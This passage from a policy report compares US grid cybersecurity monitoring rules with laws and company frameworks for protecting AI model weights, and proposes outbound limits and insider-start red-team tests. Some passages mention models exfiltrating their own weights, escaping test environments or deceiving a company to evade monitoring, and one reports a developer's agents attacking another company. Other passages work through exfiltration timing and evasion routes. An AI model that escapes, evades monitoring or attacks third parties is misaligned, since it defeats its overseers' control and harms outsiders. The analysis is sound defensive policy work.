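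FERC has given conflicting estimates of how many companies will bear the cost. In the 2025 order, it estimated that 400 companies would have more paperwork and that only a "minimal number" of them would be small. In a supporting statement for the White House budget office, it estimated that 714 companies would be affected, about 400 of them small. The difference matters because small utilities are less able to hire a specialist or run their own security center.

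FERC suggested that alert thresholds and baselines, which it offered as a way to reduce alert fatigue, would also lower costs because utilities would have less data to store and protect. Investigators would also have less data to use.

The industry's cost evidence was also weak. ITC and TAPS argued that the costs of covering all medium impact systems would far exceed the benefits. FERC thought the benefits of its 2025 extension would outweigh the costs. Neither side could prove its case without figures for the cost of sensors and analysts or the number of attacks that monitoring would stop.

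Equipment and cost explain the early part of the delay before 2022 better than the later part. In 2008, some utilities said they lacked the technology to review even their access logs efficiently. But the basic method of internal monitoring was not new when FERC proposed requiring it. FERC cited *Applied Network Security Monitoring*, a book by Chris Sanders and Jason Smith, for the method's three stages of collection, detection and analysis. FERC dates the book to November 2013, the month it approved version 5.

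A book does not prove that suitable tools for substations were on sale that year. But by early 2022, NERC had a guide to installing sensors inside a perimeter, and at least one utility, Consumers, was monitoring most of the networks inside its perimeters.

### What FERC and the industry believed about the threat

FERC thought a perimeter could be breached, so in 2008 it ordered a second security measure in case the first failed. But the second measure also protected the perimeter, so the usual response to a weak barrier was to add another. After the first Ukrainian outage, FERC ordered checks on suppliers.

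FERC's view changed in the 19 months between its June 2020 inquiry and its January 2022 proposal, as federal policy and the evidence of the threat changed. The SolarWinds compromise became public in December 2020, and the Colonial Pipeline attack and President Biden's order on zero trust followed in May 2021. The requirements for traffic inside the perimeter barely changed over the same period, and no new invention had suddenly made monitoring possible.

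Given this timing, beliefs about the threat best explain the delay before 2022. The main objection is that the Ukrainian attack had already shown what an intruder with valid credentials could do. FERC may have given that attack less weight because it happened abroad and hit distribution companies of a kind that the CIP standards do not cover. SolarWinds, by contrast, reached American utilities directly, through software they had installed.

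Reliance on voluntary action made it easier to delay the rules. Government agencies and NERC had offered guidance, information sharing and, in 2021, the 100-day plan. Voluntary action lets utilities with skilled staff start early, and others can learn from their mistakes before a regulator sets the requirements.

Dragos, which sells monitoring systems, reports that only 46 percent of the industrial environments it assessed had adequate network monitoring. Companies that pay for an assessment may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many companies had not installed adequate monitoring on their own, even after years of official advice.

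FERC kept using voluntary measures after it ordered mandatory monitoring. Congress had told it in a 2021 infrastructure law to create financial incentives for utilities to invest in cybersecurity. FERC did so in April 2023 with Order No. 893, three months after its monitoring order. Under this rule, a utility can ask to treat eligible cybersecurity expenses as an asset, which lets it recover the money from customers over a period of up to five years and earn a return in the meantime.

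FERC listed two kinds of spending in advance as eligible for the incentive: internal network monitoring and participation in a government-supported threat-sharing program. The incentive is for voluntary spending, so it is most useful to utilities that install monitoring before they have to, or at sites the mandatory rule leaves out. But customers may pay extra for work that a utility would have done anyway.

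Order No. 893 came too late to explain the 14 years without a directive, but it shows that FERC saw incentives and mandates as compatible. A belief in voluntary action therefore need not have ruled out an earlier requirement.

### Whether caution was justified

Some commenters thought FERC was right to be careful because monitoring could interfere with the grid. ITC warned about congestion on its networks. NERC said utilities might have to upgrade communication links at low impact sites to avoid delays that affect real-time operations. FERC's list of monitoring tools includes firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, which can block traffic, so a badly tuned system could cause an outage.

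The trade associations wanted utilities to begin with high impact systems so they could "gather operational experience" with the technology. This is a sensible approach for equipment that has to work without interruption. NERC did something similar when it set earlier compliance dates for control centers than for substations.

These concerns support a gradual start more than they support having no rule. A utility can monitor passively and leave automatic blocking turned off. FERC could have required monitoring at a few large control centers first. It could also have ordered a study with a one-year deadline when it approved version 5 in 2013, as it later did for low impact systems.

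Waiting also had risks. Dragos says a group it blames for the 2015 power outage in Ukraine systematically probed US operator interfaces, meters and remote gateways between March and July 2025. At the time, no CIP standard in force required utilities to monitor traffic inside their perimeters.

If FERC had proposed internal monitoring when it approved version 5 in November 2013, and the later stages had taken the same 80 months, the first control centers would have had to comply by July 2020, five months before the SolarWinds compromise became public. The tools were less mature then, so the work might have taken longer, and the monitoring might still have missed the attackers. But utilities that had installed the compromised software on their control networks would have had recorded traffic to search.

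## What AI weight-protection rules require against an intruder already inside

The main rules on protecting model weights account for the possibility that a thief may already be inside the company, but most let the developer decide what to do about it. The European Union's voluntary code lists specific measures, including intrusion detection. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. According to POWER, FERC's July 2026 order on data centers concerns their effect on grid stability, not the security of weights.

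A security rule can require an organization to keep intruders out, limit what someone inside can reach, detect movement inside the network, or prove any of this to an outsider. The AI rules are most detailed about the first two.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and regulators often describe weight security with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer and steal its weights. They then defined five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

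| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organizations, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these organizations |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a developer that claims only SL2 is not claiming it could stop a dishonest employee. An outsider with a stolen employee account poses a similar problem.

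RAND recommended storing weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and strengthening the interfaces through which people and programs use a model. It also recommended insider-threat programs and tests by outside red teams. It thought developers could not yet reach SL5, which would take years of research and help from government.

The levels are hard to audit because they describe results, and later projects have tried to turn them into specific controls. In 2025, the SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, began working on what a developer would have to build to reach the highest level. In August 2025, NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, including one for AI developers. An overlay selects and adapts measures from NIST's general catalog of security controls for one kind of system. An auditor could check these measures more easily than a security level, but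 developers would not have to follow them.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way to meet this duty. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations it covers. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed.

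A company that signs the code must first set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state attackers from outside, and any others the company expects. The code does not require a particular RAND level, but it cites RAND's report as guidance that a company can compare its measures with.

The company must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It has no such duty for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

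An appendix to the code lists the security measures. Sorted by purpose, the main ones are:

| Purpose | Measures in the code |
|---|---|
| Keep intruders out | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, software updates, rules on portable storage, restricted entry to data centers |
| Limit what an insider can reach | Access only for the people and software that need it, with a check at least every six months; encryption of stored weights; background checks; isolation of models from other systems |
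| Detect activity inside | Alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage; detection tools on all networks and devices; a security team to respond |
| Prove it to an outsider | A written report to the EU's AI Office; outside security reviews in some cases |

Some measures serve more than one purpose. For example, the code calls for a registry of every device and location that stores weights, which helps the company reduce the number of copies and gives investigators a list to compare with what they find.

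Unlike CIP-015-1, the code lists zero trust architecture among its measures for controlling network access. Its section on insider threats also covers "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", meaning a model that copies its own weights out of the company or interferes with training. The main measure against self-exfiltration is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach.

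### How much detection the code requires

The code calls for endpoint detection software "and/or" an intrusion detection system. A company could therefore comply with the text by installing endpoint software and no network sensors. CIP-015-1, by contrast, requires at least some data from the network.

The code calls for detection tools on "all networks and devices", which is broader coverage than under the grid standard, which lets a utility choose where to collect data if it documents its reasons. But the code's appendix does not mention a baseline of normal traffic or how long a company should keep its monitoring data. It calls for a security team to watch alerts from endpoint software but does not mention alerts from network tools.

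If an intruder takes over the open session of a researcher who works on an unreleased model, the multi-factor check does not stop the intruder, because the researcher has already passed it. The company's access rules do not stop the intruder either if the researcher's job requires direct access to the weights.

The intruder first copies the weights to another company server. The code does not require a copy alert in this case, because the company manages that server. The company's registry does not list the new location, but someone would have to compare the registry with the servers to find that out. A network sensor might record an unusually large transfer between two machines. Endpoint software might flag the copying or classify it as ordinary research.

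The intruder then sends the weights to a machine outside the company. That machine is an unmanaged device, so the copy alert should go off. By then some of the data may already have left, and the code does not require the system to block the transfer as well as report it.

Limits on access could stop this attack earlier. Under the code, companies should reduce the number of people who can reach weights without going through a hardened interface. Such an interface might let the researcher send the model questions and read its answers without handling the weights. The code also mentions limiting the rate of output from interfaces with access to weights.

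Another measure is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a program uses it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read the weights. The code requires this only "as appropriate", so the company decides when the extra protection is worthwhile.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must explain the choice to the AI Office. It can also phase measures in as its models become more capable. Utilities have similar freedom under the "per system capability" wording, but only where a device cannot comply.

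### What the AI Office can check

Before putting a model on the market, a company must write a Model Report that describes its Security Goal, its security measures and how they meet the goal. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the market. The office gets the full text, except for any details that national security law requires the company to remove.

The company must include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. However, the code's objective is to get outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that considers its own security staff good enough could argue that it does not need an outside review. The code also calls for frequent red-teaming, but the company's own employees can do it.

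The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Within the first month, the Commission used these powers to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later confirmed the requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With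 AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said the Commission did not send them to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

The Commission has not named the companies. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) says they reportedly include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It says the Commission asked them for documents on their internal security practices, including how they test models for cybersecurity risks, what stops a model from taking unapproved actions, and how they respond when a model gets out of its test environment.

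These questions are mainly about what a model might do rather than about a person stealing one. The answers could still reveal a good deal about internal monitoring, since a company has to detect a model's escape before it can respond. But none of the reported questions is specifically about whether a company monitors traffic between its own machines or limits how fast data can leave.

### Three state laws with the same sentence about weights

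California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must address weight security. A smaller company with an equally capable model has some reporting duties but does not have to publish a security plan for its weights.

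California's law came first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects. One is cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

Because the law refers to internal parties, the company must address employees and contractors as well as hackers, but the law does not specify how. A company could describe background checks, encryption, network sensors or some mixture, and the sentence does not require it to detect movement inside its network. The law also does not define "unreleased", which most naturally covers any weights the company has not published, even if customers can already use the model online.

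New York's RAISE Act uses the same sentence (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It demands slightly more of the framework as a whole, which must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless describes the two states' frameworks as identical. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

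Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The engrossed bill, an earlier text published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's wording on weights. The laws differ more in timing and proof:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
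| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, in the engrossed bill |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

In all three texts, the clause on theft of weights counts it as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a company discovered that an intruder had copied its newest model, but nobody had yet used the copy to hurt anyone, that clause would not require a report. Another part of the definition might apply, for instance if a model deceived the company to get around its monitoring, but an ordinary theft by a person could go unreported to the state.

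The laws give outsiders some way to check a company's promises. California and New York prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

A company can leave details out of the published framework to protect its cybersecurity. This is reasonable, since a public map of its sensors would help an intruder avoid them. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. But the public may learn only that the company monitors its network, not how much of the network it monitors.

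A company can also weaken its framework without prior approval from California or New York, though both states require it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The agency that oversees New York's law could later write rules requiring companies to report or publish more information about security.

### What an Illinois auditor will examine

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move away from relying on developers' self-reporting. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the company complied with the law and examine its internal compliance controls.

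The engrossed bill describes the audit in more detail. The company and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company could require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and could restrict copying or note-taking.

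The auditor then writes a report that covers any material failures to comply and recommends improvements. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials can ask for access to it, but the company may still redact it.

Such an audit could show whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework. If the company has committed to having two employees approve any access to stored weights, the auditor can look for an access that only one person approved. A commitment to "appropriate monitoring" gives the auditor much less to test, as does a utility's vague rationale under CIP-015-1.

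The bill requires the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but does not specifically require experience in network security. It also does not require the auditor to attempt a break-in, though a company could arrange a red-team test and show the auditor the results.

### What developers have promised

The state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so what a company must do depends partly on how it words its framework. Three leading developers have described their protections quite differently.

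In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the model's weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. These measures mainly limit what an intruder can do after getting in, although an unusual amount of outgoing traffic can also trigger an alert.

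Anthropic aimed this level of security at sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state. Its policy at the time excluded from this aim "sophisticated insiders", such as employees who already had lasting access to systems that process weights. It also excluded insiders whom a state had recruited or compromised. The two-person rule might still stop some of these people, but Anthropic did not promise that its defenses as a whole would.

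OpenAI said in June 2024 that its research network required more than one person to approve access to stored weights. It also said that computers in the research environment could send data only to approved internet addresses, and that it used detection tools as further protection.

OpenAI's limit controlled where data could go, while Anthropic's controlled how fast it could leave. An intruder might get around a list of approved addresses by uploading weights to an account on an approved service. A rate limit would slow that upload but might not stop a patient intruder. A company can use both limits to offset some of the weaknesses of each.

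Google DeepMind tied its February 2025 framework to RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help to someone developing weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research without automating it, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The framework therefore recommended protection against insiders for only some dangerous models.

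These descriptions are based on what each company had published at the time, and companies often revise their frameworks. They also give outsiders little basis for judging how well internal detection works. Anthropic, for example, did not publish the rate limit it used.

### Outbound limits and the time it takes to notice

A rate limit is useful because weights are large. The time needed to copy them is:

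copying time = size of the weights in bits / outbound rate in bits per second

Take a hypothetical model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At different limits, an intruder would need:

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

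The limit on outbound data has to cover every route out of the network. An intruder who finds two separate routes can halve the time needed to steal the weights, and one who compresses the weights can shorten it further. The company also has to leave enough capacity for normal work. If it sends large amounts of data to customers from the same systems, an intruder may be able to hide the weights in that traffic.

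Whether the delay is long enough depends on how quickly the company notices a problem and stops the transfer. One incident in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long noticing can take. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had likely attacked another company between July 11 and 13. That was nine days after the attack began.

If detection took nine days, a limit of 100 megabits per second would not have prevented the theft of the hypothetical model, because the copying would have finished on the first day. At 10 megabits per second, the company would have had only a few hours left to act. The agents were not stealing OpenAI's weights, and a company may watch its weights more closely than its test systems, so it might detect a real theft sooner. Detection might also take longer if the thief were a careful person with a valid account.

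The state reporting deadlines do not shorten this delay, because California's 15 days begin when the company discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

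## Which lessons from the grid rules carry over to model weights

The history of the grid rules supports requiring AI developers to monitor traffic inside their networks from the start, protect the systems that control access, cover every place that stores weights, and undergo tests that begin with an intruder already inside. Applying CIP-015-1 unchanged would work poorly, though, because a thief may need only hours to copy a model, and the developer cannot get the stolen copy back.

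### Earlier comparisons with the grid

The most detailed comparison is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, in which Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) examined the CIP standards alongside security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They concluded that such rules need clear requirements, an overseer with enough authority and staff, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. They had little data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they could not say which rules worked best.

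The RAND researchers also found that the reasons for regulating the grid and model weights differ. Utilities depend on one another, so one careless company can endanger the whole grid. For stolen weights, the researchers saw a closer parallel in chemical and nuclear plants, where a breach mainly harms people outside the company. The company may therefore spend less on security than the public would want.

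Christopher Covino, writing for the think tank CEPA in 2024, called NERC's arrangement with FERC a good model for AI, because the industry supplies the expertise and the government supervises. He accepted that critics would worry about lax standards and industry capture, and that the arrangement had taken decades to develop.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, also wants an industry body under government supervision, like FINRA, the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers. Although FERC can order a standard, he thinks its powers are too weak because it "cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response". Under his proposal, the government supervisor could write the rule itself if the industry body failed to respond adequately. In September 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a body modeled on FINRA (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA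 for AI sounds odd*, 2026).

CIP-015-1 partly supports Thomas, because FERC could not widen the standard itself and could only order NERC to do so. But TSA, which can write its own rules, still had to replace its main pipeline directive within a year.

These papers mostly compare institutions. The lessons about what to monitor and how to test it are inferences from the history of the two monitoring standards.

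### A utility can restore power, but a developer cannot recall weights

In 2015, the Ukrainian power companies failed to notice intruders for months but restored power within hours. A grid attack can do lasting harm if it damages large equipment or cuts off a hospital, but a utility that detects an intruder late can still limit the outage and repair its systems.

Even if a developer locks the intruder out and resets every password after discovering a completed theft, the thief still has the model and can run it on other computers without the developer's safeguards. The copy may lose value as newer models appear, but the developer cannot withdraw or repair it.

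CIP-015-1 requires a utility to evaluate anomalies but does not say how quickly. This is a weakness on the grid and would be a much bigger one for weights. An alert that an analyst reads on Monday is of little use if a thief finished copying the weights on Saturday, so a rule for weights also has to require measures that slow theft.

### How long copying takes

Limiting outbound transfer speed can slow the theft. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, fills 2 terabytes, twice as much as the model in the earlier example. An intruder could copy it in about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

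The theft fails if the developer notices and stops it before the copy is complete:

time to notice + time to respond < copying time

Suppose the developer's staff have a fixed chance, p, of noticing the theft on any given day and can stop it immediately once they do. The chance that they miss it for all T days of copying is (1 − p)^T. The table compares illustrative daily chances of 10 percent and 20 percent.

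| Outbound limit | Copying time | Theft succeeds, 10% daily chance of detection | Theft succeeds, 20% daily chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 98% | 96% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 82% | 66% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 14% | 2% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Doubling the daily chance of detection makes almost no difference at the highest speed, but at 10 megabits per second it cuts the thief's chance of success from 14 percent to 2 percent. Outbound limits therefore make monitoring more valuable, because they give it more time to detect the theft. The lowest row is too optimistic, since a thief whose traffic looks normal on the first day may also look normal on later days.

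Real detection times vary widely. OpenAI took nine days to discover its agents' attack, and a thief limited to 10 megabits per second would have copied just under half of the illustrative model in that time. The Littleton intruder remained undiscovered for about 300 days. The limit would have to be about 0.6 megabits per second for copying the model to take that long.

That comparison is too harsh, because an intruder spends part of the time finding a way to the weights. Internal monitoring can detect the intruder during this search and while the data is leaving. An outbound limit lengthens only the time the data takes to leave.

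Anthropic wants its limits to become low enough that even a thief who had seriously compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a cap on the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Such a cap might protect the weights even if an attacker controlled all of those servers, as long as the attacker couldn't control the equipment that enforces it.

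The main difficulty is that a developer has to send answers to its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day. A cap set at that level would let 2 terabytes out in two days. A thief who used all that capacity would crowd out the customers, who would notice, but one who used a small share might go unnoticed.

Developers can make such hiding harder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message to leave only if it matches an incoming request, using strong identity checks on privileged users, and having a procedure for revoking their access quickly.

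A thief could try to avoid alerts by sending less data each day. In the model from *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), strict alert thresholds stopped almost all theft, but inspecting so much traffic could cost more than it saved. The size of model weights helps the defender, because a thief who sent 1 gigabyte a day would need about five and a half years to copy 2 terabytes.

The example has other limits:

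- **Compression:** Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compression could cut the time needed to steal weights from months to days. Developers should therefore not base a limit on the full size of the file.
- **Partial theft:** The calculation treats an incomplete copy as a failure. It would usually be worth much less than a whole one, but an intruder could also take smaller files, such as training code, which an outbound limit would barely slow.
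- **Physical removal:** An employee who carries out a storage drive avoids the network altogether. Only physical security and controls on the machines themselves can prevent this.

### Require internal monitoring in the first version

The first CIP standards did not require internal monitoring, so utilities later needed years to fit sensors into networks they had designed without them. An early requirement would let AI developers plan for monitoring as they build each new data center.

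Developers are also better placed than utilities to comply quickly. They have fewer sites and newer equipment, and they don't have to wait for a power plant's maintenance shutdown. Most of their servers can run endpoint detection software, unlike many old relays. There are also far fewer companies to supervise, which Mitch and colleagues think could allow more direct and tailored oversight.

The main argument against copying the grid rule is that research clusters, the large groups of computers on which developers train and test models, are much harder to monitor. People start new experiments every day and move huge files between machines, including saved copies of the weights, so a transfer that would be alarming in a substation may be routine on a cluster.

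The volume of traffic makes false alarms worse. If a cluster produced 1 billion flow records a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000, analysts would receive 10,000 false alerts daily. A rule that required them to evaluate every anomaly, as CIP-015-1 does, could leave them with no time to find a real intruder.

A developer could start with the narrower task of monitoring access to the weights and every route out of the network, because far fewer people and programs have a reason to open the weights than to exchange data on the cluster. Anthropic reported that introducing limits on outbound data forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. The company was describing its own work, but the claim is plausible because it could not set a sensible limit without knowing its normal traffic.

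This approach would miss some lateral movement between ordinary research machines. Endpoint software could catch some of this movement, but an intruder who takes over a machine may be able to turn the software off. A first version of the rule could therefore require both endpoint software and some network data, at least around the weights, and extend network monitoring later.

### Include the systems that control access

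The first version of NERC's monitoring rule left out the password servers that let people into control center networks, so utilities have an extra year before they must monitor them. AI rules could avoid a similar delay by naming such systems from the start.

The need may be even greater at an AI company. Suppose a developer requires two employees to approve any access to the weights, and both approvals pass through the same identity server. An intruder who takes over that server might be able to approve a request as both employees. The two-person rule would appear to have worked, because the logs would show two valid approvals.

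The trade associations' concern about analysts' limited time also applies here. Nearly everyone in a company logs in through the identity server, so a rule covering every machine that connects to that server could expand the protected zone to the whole company.

A rule could define the zone by function, covering any system that can grant access to weights, run a program on a machine that holds them, change the outbound limit, or delete monitoring records. A payroll database would normally fall outside the zone.

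However, developers should monitor connections into these systems from ordinary office computers. The draft of CIP-015-2 excluded such connections. That would be a serious gap at an AI company, because a researcher's laptop may be the easiest place for an intruder to start.

### Cover the weights wherever they are

Under the CIP standards, whether the rules covered a printer could depend on which side of the perimeter it was on. A rule that protected only a developer's "secure research network" would have a similar flaw, because the developer may also keep copies of the weights outside it, on the servers that handle customer requests, in backups, and in data centers that belong to a cloud company.

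The EU code's registry of every device and location that stores weights is a better basis for deciding what to cover. The company would still have to protect a copy after it moved to a new location. But a registry lists only the copies the company knows about, so someone would still need to search for others.

NERC's experience with cloud computing also suggests that rules tied to a location tend to become outdated. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards that would be more flexible and better suited to cloud and other third-party systems.

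Perimeters are still a good tool for protecting weights. An outbound limit depends on one, since the developer has to decide where its network ends before it can measure what leaves. But a perimeter should not determine whether the rule applies.

The grid rules are beginning to reach AI data centers, but they are unlikely to fill the gap, because a data center could comply with all of them and still have its models stolen. FERC's July 2026 order requires NERC to file a plan by March 2027 for a second phase of standards on large computing facilities, according to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026). The think tank IFP notes that NERC has so far issued only a voluntary guideline that includes cybersecurity advice for these facilities, and argues that NERC has moved too slowly.

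The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes more broadly that the government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. It argues that no company can defend alone against weaknesses that span several companies. The designation would help with shared suppliers and information about attacks, but it would not by itself specify what developers should monitor.

### Start the test with an intruder inside

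The hypothetical utility with one badly placed sensor would probably have passed an audit under CIP-015-1, because its documents were in order. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar problem at the US Department of Defense, which once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Auditors who checked a sample of contractors in 2019 found that some had not even set up multi-factor authentication.

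Technical checks can mislead too. Companies that handle payment cards have to pass automated scans for known weaknesses. Independent researchers found that some scanning tools missed them, so companies with serious flaws could still receive certificates.

European finance has a more demanding kind of test, under a framework called TIBER-EU. In the version published by the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), skilled testers attack a financial company's live systems using methods based on current threats. Each system in the test has at least one "flag", a goal such as reaching confidential data. Only a small control team at the company knows about the test, so the security staff have to respond as they would to a real attack.

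Real attackers may spend months preparing, while testers have limited time and must obey the law. The company can therefore give testers a "leg-up", such as an account, a device or information about its network, but it should not give them the flag or turn off its security controls. A leg-up lets testers examine what happens after a break-in, even if they could not have broken in within the time available.

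The EU adopted a law in December 2022 that provides for tests of this kind (ECB, 2025). Critical financial companies must undergo one every three years, QA Financial reports.

A test for an AI developer could work as follows:

1. The developer gives outside testers a researcher's laptop and an ordinary account.
2. It places a dummy file the size of a model's weights in the same kind of storage, with the same protection.
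3. The testers try to reach the file and copy it out of the network without alerting the security staff.
4. An observer records when the staff notice, when they stop the transfer, and how much of the file has left.

This test would show whether the developer can notice and stop a theft before the copy is complete. The dummy file would let the testers run the whole attack without putting real weights at risk.

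Such tests cost money and could disrupt live systems. The European framework requires a risk assessment and lets the control team stop the test at any time. The result depends on the testers' skill and the route they choose, so a pass does not prove that the developer would stop a different attacker. A test held every three years would soon be out of date on a network that changes every day, but a developer could run smaller exercises between the full ones.

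Live testing is easier to justify for AI research than for the grid, where FERC let utilities test a copy of the system instead. A failed test on a research cluster might ruin an expensive training run, but it would not cause a blackout.

Mitch and colleagues outline a mandatory regime in which government specialists would test the developers of the most powerful models. Developers would also report every quarter how long they took to detect and respond to incidents. These figures would be useful alongside a test but would leave out any intruder the developer never noticed.

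### Would detailed rules freeze weak practice?

AI security is a young field, and a law that named particular tools could require methods that soon become outdated. Mitch and colleagues found an example in the rules for chemical plants, where the responsible department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade and some companies no longer found it relevant. A security expert also told them that detailed rules can turn security into a "check-the-box" exercise.

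The usual approach is to set an objective and let companies choose how to meet it. CIP-015-1 does this, but its weakness is that the utilities choosing the sensors also pay for them. The RAND researchers warn more generally that flexible rules can lead companies to spend too little on important protections. They want the overseer to review each company's security plan, although auditors may disagree about what is good enough.

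Testing can make a flexible rule easier to enforce. If the objective is to stop an attacker before they finish copying the weights, a developer can use network sensors, endpoint software, strict outbound limits or some new method. The overseer does not have to approve each choice in advance, because the test shows whether the combination stopped the attack being tested.

Some fixed requirements would still make sense, such as multi-factor authentication and a registry of weights. Both are unlikely to become bad ideas, and an auditor can check them easily. Mitch and colleagues also favor combining a fixed minimum for every covered developer with objectives for the harder task of stopping a foreign government.

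A test can also become outdated. If testers use the same laptop and route every time, developers will learn to guard that route and neglect others. The European framework reduces this risk by basing most scenarios on recent attacks and allowing one scenario per test to use methods that nobody has yet seen in practice.
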